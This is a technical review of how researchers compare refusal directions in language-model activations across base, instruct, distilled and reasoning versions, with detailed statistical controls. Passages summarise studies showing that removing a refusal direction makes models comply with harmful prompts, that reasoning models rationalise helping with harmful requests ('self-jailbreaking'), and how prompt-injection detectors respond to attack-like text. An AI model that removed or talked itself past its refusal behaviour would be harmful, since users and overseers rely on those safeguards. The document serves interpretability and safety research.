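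The starting model's behaviour also suggests earlier post-training. Before further training, it answered 33.3% of harmful prompts in a set based on the benchmark StrongREJECT, compared with 65.5% for Llama and 72.1% for Gemma. It also refused 17.2% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, while Llama refused 6.0% and Gemma 0.4%. If the starting model was the post-trained release, the Qwen cosines show how further training changes an existing refusal direction, and the difference in thinking mode may account for part of the reasoning version's distance from the others.

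Two versions whose directions have a high cosine similarity can still refuse at very different rates. In Llama, the version with ordinary fine-tuning still answered 34.3% of the harmful prompts, compared with 1.2% for the ORPO version and 6.7% for the reasoning version. In Gemma, the figures were 31.0%, 0.0% and 7.9%, in the same order. The ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO versions had the most similar directions, but the first refused harmful prompts least often and the second most often. The direction's length, or the way later layers respond to it, must account for part of that difference.

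### How reasoning moves the measurement

The reasoning version's direction may also differ because the model reasons before it answers. An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and helping at the end of the prompt, because its next token begins the answer. A model that always starts with reasoning produces the same opening marker whether it will refuse or help. If researchers read activations at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, the ordinary model's direction will partly reflect the coming choice between "I cannot" and a helpful opening. The reasoning model's direction may reflect this choice much less, even if the model still represents harm and refusal in the same way.

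Nguyen and colleagues don't specify the token position they used, but two of their observations are relevant to this explanation. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations, scaled by average activation size, peaked in the later middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO. In the reasoning versions, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak, as one might expect if the model's answer were not yet determined.

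Unlike the Gemma and Qwen versions, the Llama reasoning model often skipped the reasoning trace and refused directly, especially on prompts from the collection used to compute the directions. Its direction was still distinct from the others, so a delayed decision is unlikely to be the whole cause in Llama, though it may matter more in the other two families.

### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

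Yamaguchi and colleagues studied when a reasoning model's refusal becomes fixed, whether at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning trace or after it. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two other reasoning models. For each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, they generated up to five traces, then five answers from each trace. A language model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

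If the result were already determined by the end of the prompt, different traces should lead to the same result. The researchers compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a trace. Fixing the trace lowered the standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in the distilled Llama model and from 0.230 to 0.118 in the distilled Qwen model.

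These averages overstate the effect, because answers in small groups often agree by chance. Suppose there are five traces with five answers each, and one of the 25 answers scores 1 while the rest score 0. The standard deviation across all 25 is 0.196. Within the group containing the 1 it is 0.4, and within the other four it is zero, so the average within a group is 0.08. That is less than half of 0.196, even if the trace had no influence on the answers.

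Individual prompts give much stronger evidence. For one request about identity theft, five traces from the distilled Llama model led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Each average came from ten answers that all received the same score. Since the prompt was the same, the trace must have determined whether the model refused.

The researchers then looked for where in the trace this happened. They selected 32 prompts whose outcome depended on the trace, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, the variation among continuations dropped sharply near the beginning of the trace, often after one sentence. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason about safety policies through reinforcement learning, it fell more gradually.

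Small differences in how the trace opened could reverse the outcome. When it began by describing someone asking for the harmful material, the distilled Llama model nearly always refused, and all nine openings of this kind had average scores of 0.07 or lower. Compliance was usually much more common when the trace began with the model trying to work out the answer for itself, with average scores as high as 0.99. The trace can itself sustain a refusal because the model computes every later token from the text before it.

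The same openings had broadly similar effects on refusal in the distilled Qwen model. The two models have different base models but the same teacher, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1. But they didn't test the openings on a model with another teacher, and many language models might respond the same way.

These results come from prompts chosen because the trace mattered. On many other prompts, the models refused or complied every time, and they could have decided at any point. The models may also make some decisions while writing the final answer, since the results still varied when the trace was fixed, although part of that variation may reflect how detailed the answers were.

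### Two refusal directions in one reasoning model

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, within each model, the cosine between the refusal direction from the end of the prompt and the one averaged over the whole trace was generally low. Comparing one model's prompt direction with another model's trace direction could therefore give a low cosine even if training had changed nothing.

Removing a direction tests how much the model's refusal depends on it. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, removing the trace direction from the distilled Llama model raised its average compliance score to 0.89, while removing the end-of-prompt direction raised it to only 0.29. In the distilled Qwen model, removing the end-of-prompt direction had a slightly larger effect than removing the trace direction (0.82 against 0.71). Comparing directions only at the end of the prompt could therefore miss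 much of what controls refusal in the Llama model but capture it fairly well in the Qwen model.

Some of the increase in compliance may come from worse reasoning about the request. Removing the trace direction typically reduced performance on mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% of its original level.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compare directions within each model but don't report the cosines between the directions of a distilled model, its base and its instruct sibling. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama family, those three cosines would help to show whether the distilled and instruct models inherited similar directions from the base or developed them through similar training. If the two models' directions were much more alike than we would expect from their cosines with the base, safety training and distillation from DeepSeek-R1 would probably each have produced a similar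 direction.

For a fair comparison, researchers would need to take activations at the same point in the same text. They could give all three models a prompt followed by an identical reasoning trace, then read activations at several positions. This would avoid comparing a model that is about to answer with one that is about to start reasoning, although it would introduce another mismatch because the base and instruct models wouldn't normally write that trace.

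### Harm recognition after reasoning training

Reasoning training can make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the training data covers only subjects such as mathematics. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studies models that recognise a request as harmful, then invent a reason to help. For example, a model might assume that someone asking how to steal credit card details is testing a shop's security.

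Their main example is s1.1-7B, which other researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of reasoning about science, mathematics and puzzles. It gave harmful answers to 80.2% of StrongREJECT prompts. Unlike the two smaller R1-distilled models above, s1.1-7B started from an instruct model, so the training weakened a safety behaviour it already had.

Yong and Bach also report that the "base models" of nine reasoning models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of prompts, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. They list Llama-3.1 as the base of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A true base model is unlikely to score so low. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 65.5% of the harmful prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used, although many of those were jailbreaks. If the low figure comes from the instruct model, the comparison is between two models trained separately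 from the same base, and it doesn't show that distillation removed anything.

The reasoning models could still describe the requests as harmful. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the StrongREJECT prompts as safe or unsafe, the models labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. But every prompt in that test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The models' reasoning traces are better evidence. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way to helping, it had first correctly noted the harm.

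The researchers computed two directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. They used contrasting system prompts to make the model help or refuse for the first, and label requests as safe or unsafe for the second. Each direction was the difference between the average activations for the two contrasting sets of responses. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, so the activations could shift along one with little change along the other.

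At the last token of harmful prompts, projections onto the compliance direction were strongly negative in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and strongly positive in s1.1-7B, mainly in later layers. This change appears before the model starts its reasoning trace. Part of it may come from the trace format, because a trace usually opens by engaging with the request, which resembles the start of a helpful answer even if the model refuses later.

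The format is unlikely to explain the whole change. Yong and Bach trained a third model by repeating the s1.1-7B training with safety reasoning added to the data, and as few as 50 examples were enough to cut harmful answers to 4.9%. This model also writes traces, but its compliance projection was lower than s1.1-7B's. The projection therefore reflects something about willingness to help as well as the habit of reasoning first.

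Perceived harmfulness changed during the trace. In 102 examples from s1.1-7B, sentences that rationalised helping lowered the projection on the harmfulness direction by 2.9 on average and raised the compliance projection by 3.1. The researchers went back to the point just before each of these sentences and had the model write one that did not rationalise helping instead. These replacements changed the harmfulness projection by only 0.1 and the compliance projection by only −0.2. Because the preceding text was identical, the content of the sentence must have caused most of the difference.

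Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations immediately after a rationalising sentence made s1.1-7B refuse more often. The direction came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so at least some of the link between perceived harm and refusal survived the reasoning training. The model still recognised harm even though it no longer refused reliably, but this recognition varied as it reasoned. A harmfulness direction measured only at the end of the prompt could therefore look intact even though the model later treats the same request as much less harmful.

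## High similarity without an inherited concept

Even cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, which Budathoki and colleagues found for their plain-format students, do not necessarily mean that a concept of harm or refusal survived training. Two difference vectors may point in similar directions for other reasons, each of which requires a separate control: training may have changed very little, both vectors may reflect the wording or format of the prompts, a few large coordinates may dominate them, or two sibling models may have learned similar things separately.

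### When training has changed very little

A short or light round of fine-tuning leaves most directions in a model nearly unchanged. The refusal direction will then have a high cosine similarity with the original, but so will the directions for French versus English or for questions versus statements. Refusal has persisted in this case only because fine-tuning changed so little, so the result doesn't show that models preserve safety-relevant concepts in particular.

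Comparing the cosine with its chance level of 1/√d tests only whether the parent's and child's vectors are unrelated, which nobody would expect, so it can't show whether the child inherited the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested 17 concepts in 29 base models by removing either the concept's direction or one of ten random directions from the activations, then measuring how much less clearly the concept separated. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, excluding cases where the separation didn't fall. Removing a random direction reduced it by only about 1/d. A concept direction therefore easily exceeds a random baseline, which reflects only the number of dimensions.

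A better baseline is the cosine similarity between the two models' directions for control concepts that the training didn't target. Researchers choose perhaps 20 such concepts, compute a difference-in-means direction for each in both models, and record the cosine between each concept's two directions.

Suppose the control cosines average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the cosine for refusal is 0.80, in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Chance cosines have a standard deviation of 1/64, so 0.80 is about 51 standard deviations above chance, but it is also more than four standard deviations below the control average. The comparison with chance alone would suggest that refusal had persisted remarkably well, but the comparison with the controls shows that training changed refusal much more than it changed a typical control concept. If the control concepts had averaged 0.60 instead,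 the same 0.80 would make refusal unusually stable.

The control directions have to come from the same layer and token position as the refusal direction, and from about as many prompts. They should also separate their two groups of prompts about as clearly as the refusal direction does. If a model barely distinguishes a concept, the direction for that concept will be noisy, which lowers its cosine similarity and makes refusal look more stable by comparison.

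Several control concepts are necessary because one doesn't show how much the cosine normally varies between concepts. Du and colleagues used only truthfulness, which was enough because the contrast with refusal was so large. It would not have been enough to interpret a cosine of 0.80 for refusal against 0.90 for truthfulness. With 20 controls, refusal would have the lowest of the 21 cosines only about 5% of the time if it behaved like any other concept.

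Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, used unrelated concepts in this way, though for a different measurement. He compared Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B with their instruct models and measured how many dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the change that post-training makes to activations on harmful requests. He found that 12 to 17 were enough, out of at least 3,584. Contrasts such as English versus French and questions versus statements gave figures only 1.9 to 2.7 times as large, so the small number is weak evidence of a compact safety mechanism. Nakamura concluded that it is typical of concepts that models represent as directions, rather than specific to safety training.

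The distillation results lack a baseline of this kind. Control concepts would probably also have cosines near 0.99 in the plain-format students, since those students had changed little in the chat template. Controls matter more for the Gemma student that was trained in the chat template and had a cosine of 0.53. Control cosines of 0.95 would mean that distillation affected refusal in particular, while cosines of 0.60 would mean that it rotated almost every direction.

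### Topic and wording

When two related models are given the same harmful and harmless prompts, their difference-in-means directions will both include the differences in topic and phrasing between the two sets of prompts. Those shared parts can produce a high cosine similarity even if the models represent harm quite differently.

Suppose each model's difference vector is the sum of a wording component of length 3, which points the same way in both models, and a harm component of length 1. The two harm components are perpendicular to each other and to the wording component. Both vectors then have length √10 and their dot product is 9, so their cosine is 0.9 even though the models have nothing in common in how they represent harm.

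Classifier results suggest that wording can account for a large part of the difference. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used last-token, last-layer activations from instruct models to train classifiers to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, the same datasets Du and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier labelled 99.5% of prompts correctly. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the AdvBench prompts with harmless content but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifier labelled only 20.6% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0%.

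A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using the model's activations, was 84% to 100% accurate on similar pairs of datasets. Single words also caused errors in the activation classifiers, which flagged 40% to 80% of the innocent questions in XSTest.

Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that such classifiers learn surface patterns rather than harmfulness. Their results don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. The training data contained no harmless requests phrased like those in AdvBench, so the classifiers could solve the task from phrasing alone. A difference-in-means direction computed from the same prompts also confounds phrasing with harmfulness.

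A second experiment measured both parts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or tool result that an AI agent will read. They computed a difference-in-means direction for detecting such attacks, then tested it on Qwen3-8B with four kinds of added text:

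| Text added to the agent's context | Average score along the direction | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless text with no command | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless command, phrased like an attack | 8.6 | 98% |
| Malicious command | 21.5 | 100% |

At the threshold the researchers used, the direction detects out-of-place commands, whether or not they are harmful. The average score rises by 23.1 from ordinary content to a harmless command and by another 12.9 from a harmless command to a malicious one, so nearly two thirds of the total increase is unrelated to harm.

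The remaining third may well reflect harm. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues held the phrasing fixed and varied only what the command asked for, harmful and harmless goals still separated almost perfectly, including goals they hadn't used to fit the direction. The separation fell to 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects. A cosine between two models' versions of the original direction would mix both parts and weight the larger one more.

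*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from two tests that refusal directions mainly track the reason for the refusal, not the topic of the prompt. In one test, the researchers rewrote 32 prompts to keep their topic but draw a different kind of refusal, and computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts. They then added this direction to the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT on 50 harmful requests and counted how often the model gave the new reason for refusing. The method didn't work for every reason, plausibly because the model still recognised some rewritten requests as harmful and refused them on safety grounds.

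The most direct control is matched pairs of prompts that differ only in what makes the model refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 groups of four such prompts. Each group shares a topic and a sentence template, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" In one prompt, the target doesn't exist, so the model should say that it can't know the answer. In another, the target is real and sensitive, so the model should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are controls, each made with a small edit to one of these prompts so that the question is answerable. The researchers tested three instruct models and versions of them with extra refusal training.

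They first asked whether the shared templates alone could make activations on the two kinds of refused prompt similar. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average cosine between the two kinds was 0.898, compared with 0.938 for the controls. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 0.983 and 0.988. The controls were more alike at every layer of all six models, so the refused prompts shared nothing that raised their similarity above what the templates already produced.

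That control concerns activations, so the cosine between two refusal directions needs a separate argument. Son and colleagues computed each direction by subtracting the activations for the controls from those for the matching refused prompts, which largely cancels the topic and template. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, measured at the layer in each model where they agree most. Both edits replace an unusual or sensitive target with a more ordinary one, so part of the agreement could come from how familiar the target is.

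They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a direction the two share. This restates the same result rather than showing stronger agreement, because the shared direction is halfway between the two. Even perpendicular vectors would each have a projection of 0.71 onto the direction halfway between them.

All of these comparisons are within one model. To compare a base model with its instruct version in the same way, researchers would compute a direction from matched pairs in each model and take the cosine between the two directions. If the usual datasets gave a cosine of 0.9 and matched pairs gave 0.3, most of the original similarity would have come from topic and wording.

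An easier test is to use different datasets for each model. Researchers could take the base model's direction from AdvBench and Alpaca, and the instruct model's from BeaverTails and Dolly. Shared wording couldn't explain a high cosine between these directions, but a low cosine would be ambiguous, because the two dataset pairs may give different directions even within a single model. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that a classifier trained on BeaverTails prompts and Alpaca in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised only 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as malicious. Researchers should therefore also compute the cosine between the two pairs' directions within each model, and compare the cross-model cosine with it.

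### Prompt format

Prompt format is less of a problem than topic for difference-in-means directions. If every prompt in one model uses the same chat template, the template's average effect is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so subtracting one mean from the other removes it. The template still affects the result if the model represents harm differently at the template's tokens.

The problem is much larger when researchers compare what training changed. They may subtract a base model's activations on harmful requests from its instruct model's, do the same for a sibling, and find a high cosine similarity between the two changes. That similarity may have nothing to do with harm, because both siblings were trained to handle conversations, and their activations on any prompt in a chat template will have changed in partly the same way.

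Nakamura measured how much this matters within each of his three model families. He took the main direction of the change between base and instruct activations on harmful requests, and computed its cosine with the instruct model's refusal direction. He calculated the change in three ways. The usual method gives the chat template only to the instruct model. The second gives the same template to both models. The third, which he calls difference-in-differences, also subtracts the average change on harmless prompts.

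| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in the instruct model only | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Same template in both models | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Change on harmless prompts also subtracted | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Using the same template for both models barely affected the direction. Most of the change on harmful requests was a shift that also occurred on harmless prompts, and a direction related to refusal appeared only after that shift was subtracted. Comparing the changes in two sibling models therefore requires subtracting the change on harmless prompts from both.

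It would be a mistake to conclude from the last row that post-training created the refusal direction. Write r for a difference-in-means vector. The average of what remains after both subtractions is

(harmful change) − (harmless change) = r(instruct) − r(base)

The instruct model's own vector is part of this expression, so a high cosine with it is likely whenever the base model's vector is short. If r(base) is a third as long as r(instruct) and points in the same direction, the cosine is exactly 1. If it is equally short but perpendicular, the cosine is still 0.95. The cosine therefore hardly distinguishes the first case, where training strengthened an inherited direction, from the second, where it added a new one.

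### A few dominant coordinates

Cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest coordinates. The contribution of coordinate i to the cosine between vectors u and v is

uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

and the cosine is the sum of these contributions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this breakdown to investigate why the activations of randomly chosen words in transformer language models tend to have high cosines with one another. They found that a handful of coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, accounted for most of the similarity.

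A later paper, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), tested nineteen text encoders, the models that turn passages into vectors for search, and found a related effect. On encoders with dominant dimensions, similarity measures that limit the influence of large values worked better than cosine. Removing those dimensions showed that they caused the gap.

Both studies compare activations of whole words or texts, whereas a refusal direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Subtracting the averages solves part of the problem because it removes constant offsets, which are a large part of why raw activations have cosines such as 0.98. If a coordinate is about 500 on every prompt, its average is about 500 in both groups and it disappears from the difference.

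Subtraction doesn't help with a coordinate that varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. If the harmful prompts are a little shorter than the harmless ones, and the large coordinate depends on length, the averages will differ by several units on that coordinate and by a fraction of a unit on the others. The large coordinate will then dominate the direction in both models. Even a chance difference between the two samples is ten times larger on that coordinate than on the others, and using the same prompts in both models can reproduce it.

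The agent study shows that removing the average harmless shift from a direction can leave in much of the variation in harmless activity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop ordinary activity from setting off their detector. Removing the average shift raised their direction's AUC for telling attacks from normal use only from 0.71 to 0.75. Also removing the main axis along which harmless activity varies, which mostly distinguished tool results from user messages, raised it to 0.91.

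Whitened cosine is the standard correction. It measures each direction relative to how much activations normally vary along it:

cos_w(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √((aᵀΣ⁻¹a)(bᵀΣ⁻¹b))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If they vary independently, the formula is the same as dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and then taking the ordinary cosine.

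The vectors a = (10, 1, 0) and b = (10, 0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, because the first coordinate dominates both. If the coordinates have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, dividing by them gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), whose cosine is only 0.5 because they share one of their two nonzero coordinates.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used this measure to compare a safety direction with a reasoning direction in the same Qwen2.5 instruct model. They estimated Σ from activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and added a ridge term of 0.001 to each diagonal entry so that the matrix could be inverted.

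This set-up would make a comparison between models unreliable. Six hundred activations can vary along at most 599 dimensions, and the larger of the two models has 3,584. The estimated variance is therefore zero along at least 2,985 dimensions, and the ridge term alone gives those dimensions a very high weight. A whitened cosine could then depend mostly on dimensions along which the sample did not vary. Researchers can avoid this by using many more activations, or by keeping only the few hundred dimensions along which activations vary most.

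The second feature is the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which makes the difference between the two groups count as ordinary variation. The formula then gives less weight to the direction under study. If the groups are four standard deviations apart, a whitened cosine of 0.9 using the covariance within each group falls to 0.68 using the covariance across both groups together. For related models, a reasonable choice is to average the two models' covariance matrices on the same neutral text.

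Whitening also gives extra weight to directions along which activations vary little. The refusal direction in OLMo-3's instruct model is one of these, so whitening could reveal a real similarity that the ordinary cosine misses, or it could magnify noise. Reporting both cosines makes sense, along with the share of the ordinary cosine that comes from its ten largest coordinates. If that share is large and the whitened cosine is much lower, the high ordinary cosine provides little information about refusal.

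### Siblings that learned the same thing separately

Researchers can use the base model's direction to calculate how much of the similarity between two models trained from that base was inherited and how much came from their separate training.

Let A and B be the siblings' refusal directions and b the base model's direction, all scaled to length 1. Let a be the cosine between A and b, and c the cosine between B and b. Each sibling's direction splits into a part along b and a remainder perpendicular to it:

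A = a·b + √(1 − a²)·u

B = c·b + √(1 − c²)·v

Here u and v are the directions of the remainders, again with length 1. Both are perpendicular to b, so multiplying A by B leaves only two terms:

cos(A, B) = ac + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))·x

where x is the cosine between u and v. The term ac is the inherited similarity, and the second term comes from whatever the remainders have in common. Statisticians use the same formula for partial correlation, the correlation between two quantities after allowing for a third.

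Suppose the siblings' directions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other but only 0.3 with the base direction. The inherited term is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the factor in front of x is 0.91, so x = (0.8 − 0.09)/0.91 = 0.78. Inheritance along the base direction accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.8, and the siblings' remainders are almost as similar as the full directions. The same 0.8 means something quite different if the siblings are closer to the base:

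| Cosine of each sibling with the base | Inherited term | Cosine between the remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.05 |

In the last row, inheritance explains all of the similarity between the siblings. When both siblings have a cosine of 0.9 with the base, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62, even if their remainders are exact opposites. High similarity between siblings that both stayed close to the base is therefore not a separate finding.

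The three versions of each model that Nguyen and colleagues trained suit this calculation well. In Gemma's last layers, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and from ORPO had a cosine of 0.72. If each had a cosine of 0.8 with the base model's direction there, x would be 0.22 and most of the similarity would be inherited. If each had a cosine of 0.5 with it, x would be 0.63, and the two kinds of training would have added much the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues plot the cosines both with the base and between versions, so the calculation needs no new experiment.

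It could also help to explain a pattern across layers. In Gemma, the directions from all three kinds of training became more similar in layers 13 to 21 and then less similar again. In Qwen, only the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO became more similar in the middle layers, and in Llama the effect was weakest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's versions have more in common because its developers distilled the base model from a larger one, but they didn't test this. If the three directions stay closer to the base direction in Gemma's layers 13 to 21, x should remain low there. A rise in x would mean that all three kinds of training changed the direction in similar ways.

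A high x doesn't prove that each sibling learned its shared component from scratch. The base model may have other refusal-related features that its own difference-in-means direction doesn't include, as Galichin and colleagues propose, and both siblings may have used them. The remainders can also share wording, format or dominant coordinates, so the earlier controls apply to x too. If b is estimated from too few prompts, noise lowers a and c, and x then includes some of the inherited similarity.

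Subtracting the base model's vector from each sibling's before comparing them creates additional similarity, because both differences contain the same subtracted vector. For example, if the difference-in-means vectors of the base and two siblings have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another, the siblings' vectors have a cosine of 0, but their changes from the base have a cosine of 0.5. The decomposition avoids this by removing only the part of each direction that lies along b.

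Researchers can look for the cause of a high x by varying the training. They could train a third sibling from the same base on ordinary instructions, with no refusals in the data, and compare its remainder with those of the other two. If it is just as similar, learning to follow instructions probably produced the shared component; otherwise, refusal training is the more likely source. Comparing siblings that learned from different teachers, or from safety datasets with no prompts in common, would show whether x depends on shared data. Researchers could also compare models from separate pretraining runs to test whether refusal training gives similar results without a common ancestor, but they would first have to align the models' axes.

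| Explanation for a high cosine | Pattern it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed very little | Unrelated concepts have equally high cosines | About 20 control concepts in the same two models, at the same layer and position |
| Both directions track topic or wording | The cosine falls when the prompts differ only in harm, and harmless requests with the same phrasing score high | Matched pairs of prompts, or different datasets for the two models |
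| Both models learned the same prompt format | Activations change in the same way on harmless prompts | The same template for every model, with the change on harmless prompts subtracted |
| A few high-variance coordinates dominate | A handful of coordinates supply most of the cosine, and the whitened cosine is much lower | Contributions by coordinate, and whitened cosine with the covariance of neutral text |
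| Siblings learned similar things separately | Both have low cosines with the base, but their remainders are similar | The base model's direction, and a sibling trained without refusals |

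## Low similarity without a lost concept

Two models can represent refusal in the same way and still yield measured directions with low cosine similarity. The very low cosine that Du and colleagues found in Llama, and the 0.155 that Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo-3, therefore do not prove on their own that post-training replaced the base model's direction. The researchers may have used too few prompts, or compared activations from different layers or tokens. Fine-tuning may have rotated the whole activation space. If refusal takes up several dimensions, each estimate may have picked out a different one.

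### Sampling noise

A difference-in-means direction is estimated from a sample of prompts, so another sample would give a slightly different vector. Let a and b be the difference vectors two models would have with unlimited prompts, and let e and f be the errors from using a finite number. The researcher then measures a + e and b + f.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to a, to b and to each other. They add almost nothing to the dot product, but they do add length:

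(a + e) · (b + f) ≈ a · b

|a + e|² ≈ |a|² + |e|²

The measured cosine is therefore too low. To find out by how much, researchers need the reliability of each estimate, which is the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate samples of prompts. By the same reasoning, the reliability of the first is ρA ≈ |a|² / (|a|² + |e|²), and likewise for ρB. Substituting both into the formula for the cosine gives

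observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρA × ρB)

An observed cosine of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 implies a true cosine of 0.60/0.79, or about 0.76.

Reliability depends on the length of the difference vector and the number of prompts. Suppose activations scatter around each group's mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and researchers use 128 prompts per group. The squared length of the error in the difference vector is then about 16. An instruct model whose difference vector has length 10 has a reliability of 100/116, or 0.86, while a base model whose vector has length 4 has a reliability of 16/32, or 0.50. Even if the two true directions were identical, their measured cosine would be about 0.66.

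*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides figures for checking the formula on real activations from Gemma-2-9B-IT. The researchers repeatedly estimated one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and a second from harmless requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. The average cosine was 0.92 between estimates of the first direction, 0.77 between estimates of the second, and 0.10 between estimates of different directions. The formula corrects the 0.10 to 0.10/√(0.92 × 0.77), or 0.12. The researchers also averaged all the estimates of each direction, which removes most of the noise, and the cosine between the two averages was also 0.12. The figures are rounded, so the exact match is partly luck, but noise clearly explains very little of the difference between the two directions.

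Noise is also unlikely to explain the cosine of 0.155 in OLMo-3. If the true cosine were 0.8 and the instruct model's direction had a reliability of 0.9, the base model's direction would need a reliability of about 0.04 to produce that value. Two samples of prompts would then give almost perpendicular directions in the base model.

### Measuring reliability

The usual way to measure reliability is to split the prompts in half and compute a direction from each half. But each half has only half the prompts, so its squared error is twice as large, and the result understates the reliability of the full sample. The standard adjustment, called the Spearman–Brown formula, is

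full-sample reliability ≈ 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

If the 0.9 and 0.7 in the first example came from split halves, the full-sample reliabilities are about 0.95 and 0.82, and the corrected cosine is 0.68 instead of 0.76. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of attention heads, corrects its correlations with half-sample reliabilities, without adjusting them to the full sample. It therefore treats the corrected values as a diagnostic rather than calibrated estimates.

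Using the same prompts in both models has the opposite effect and inflates the measured cosine. An unusual prompt can shift both models' averages in a similar way, so the errors e and f become related. If the instruct and base models again have vectors of length 10 and 4, and their true directions are perpendicular but their errors are identical, the measured cosine is 16/(√116 × √32), or 0.26, entirely because of the shared prompts.

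*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured an effect of this kind within one speech model, computing emotion directions from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions' directions came from using the same speakers for both. When each estimate used different speakers, the directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, nearly as high as the 0.65 between two estimates of the anger direction.

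Researchers can avoid both problems by splitting the prompts into halves 1 and 2 and comparing half 1 in model A with half 2 in model B, and the reverse:

true cosine ≈ √(cos(A₁, B₂) × cos(A₂, B₁)) / √(cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂))

Every cosine here compares two half-sample estimates from different prompts, so no further adjustment is needed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a correction of this form for correlations between two observers' decisions, assuming that their errors are unrelated. If the reliabilities are very low, the corrected value can exceed 1, and it is then better to report the result as inconclusive.

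Reliability varies between directions, so it needs to be measured for each one. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the split-half cosines were at least 0.91 for most concepts, but between 0.45 and 0.84 for the image vectors of emotions and spatial relations in two of the models. A direction with a reliability of 0.45 has an expected cosine of at most 0.67, even with a noise-free copy of itself. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore judges the cosine between two directions against their split-half values instead of against 1.

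High reliability shows only that more prompts of the same kind would give the same direction. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a direction computed from refused harmful and answered harmless requests in a large training pool had an average cosine of 0.70 with the direction computed from the same contrast in XSTest. Using different datasets for two models could therefore, on its own, lower the cosine between their directions by this much.

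### Overlapping bootstrap samples

Nguyen and colleagues used a bootstrap to check that the refusal directions from their different training methods were stable. They drew 64 new samples from their 256 prompts, with repeats allowed. The cosine similarities stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8.

These figures are less reassuring than split-half values of the same size would be, because all the bootstrap samples come from the same prompts. Any two samples share about 40% of the original prompts, and each resampled direction contains the original sample's error plus a new error of about the same size. Even if harmful and harmless prompts differed only by chance, two resampled directions would have a cosine of about 0.5, and each would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the direction from the full sample.

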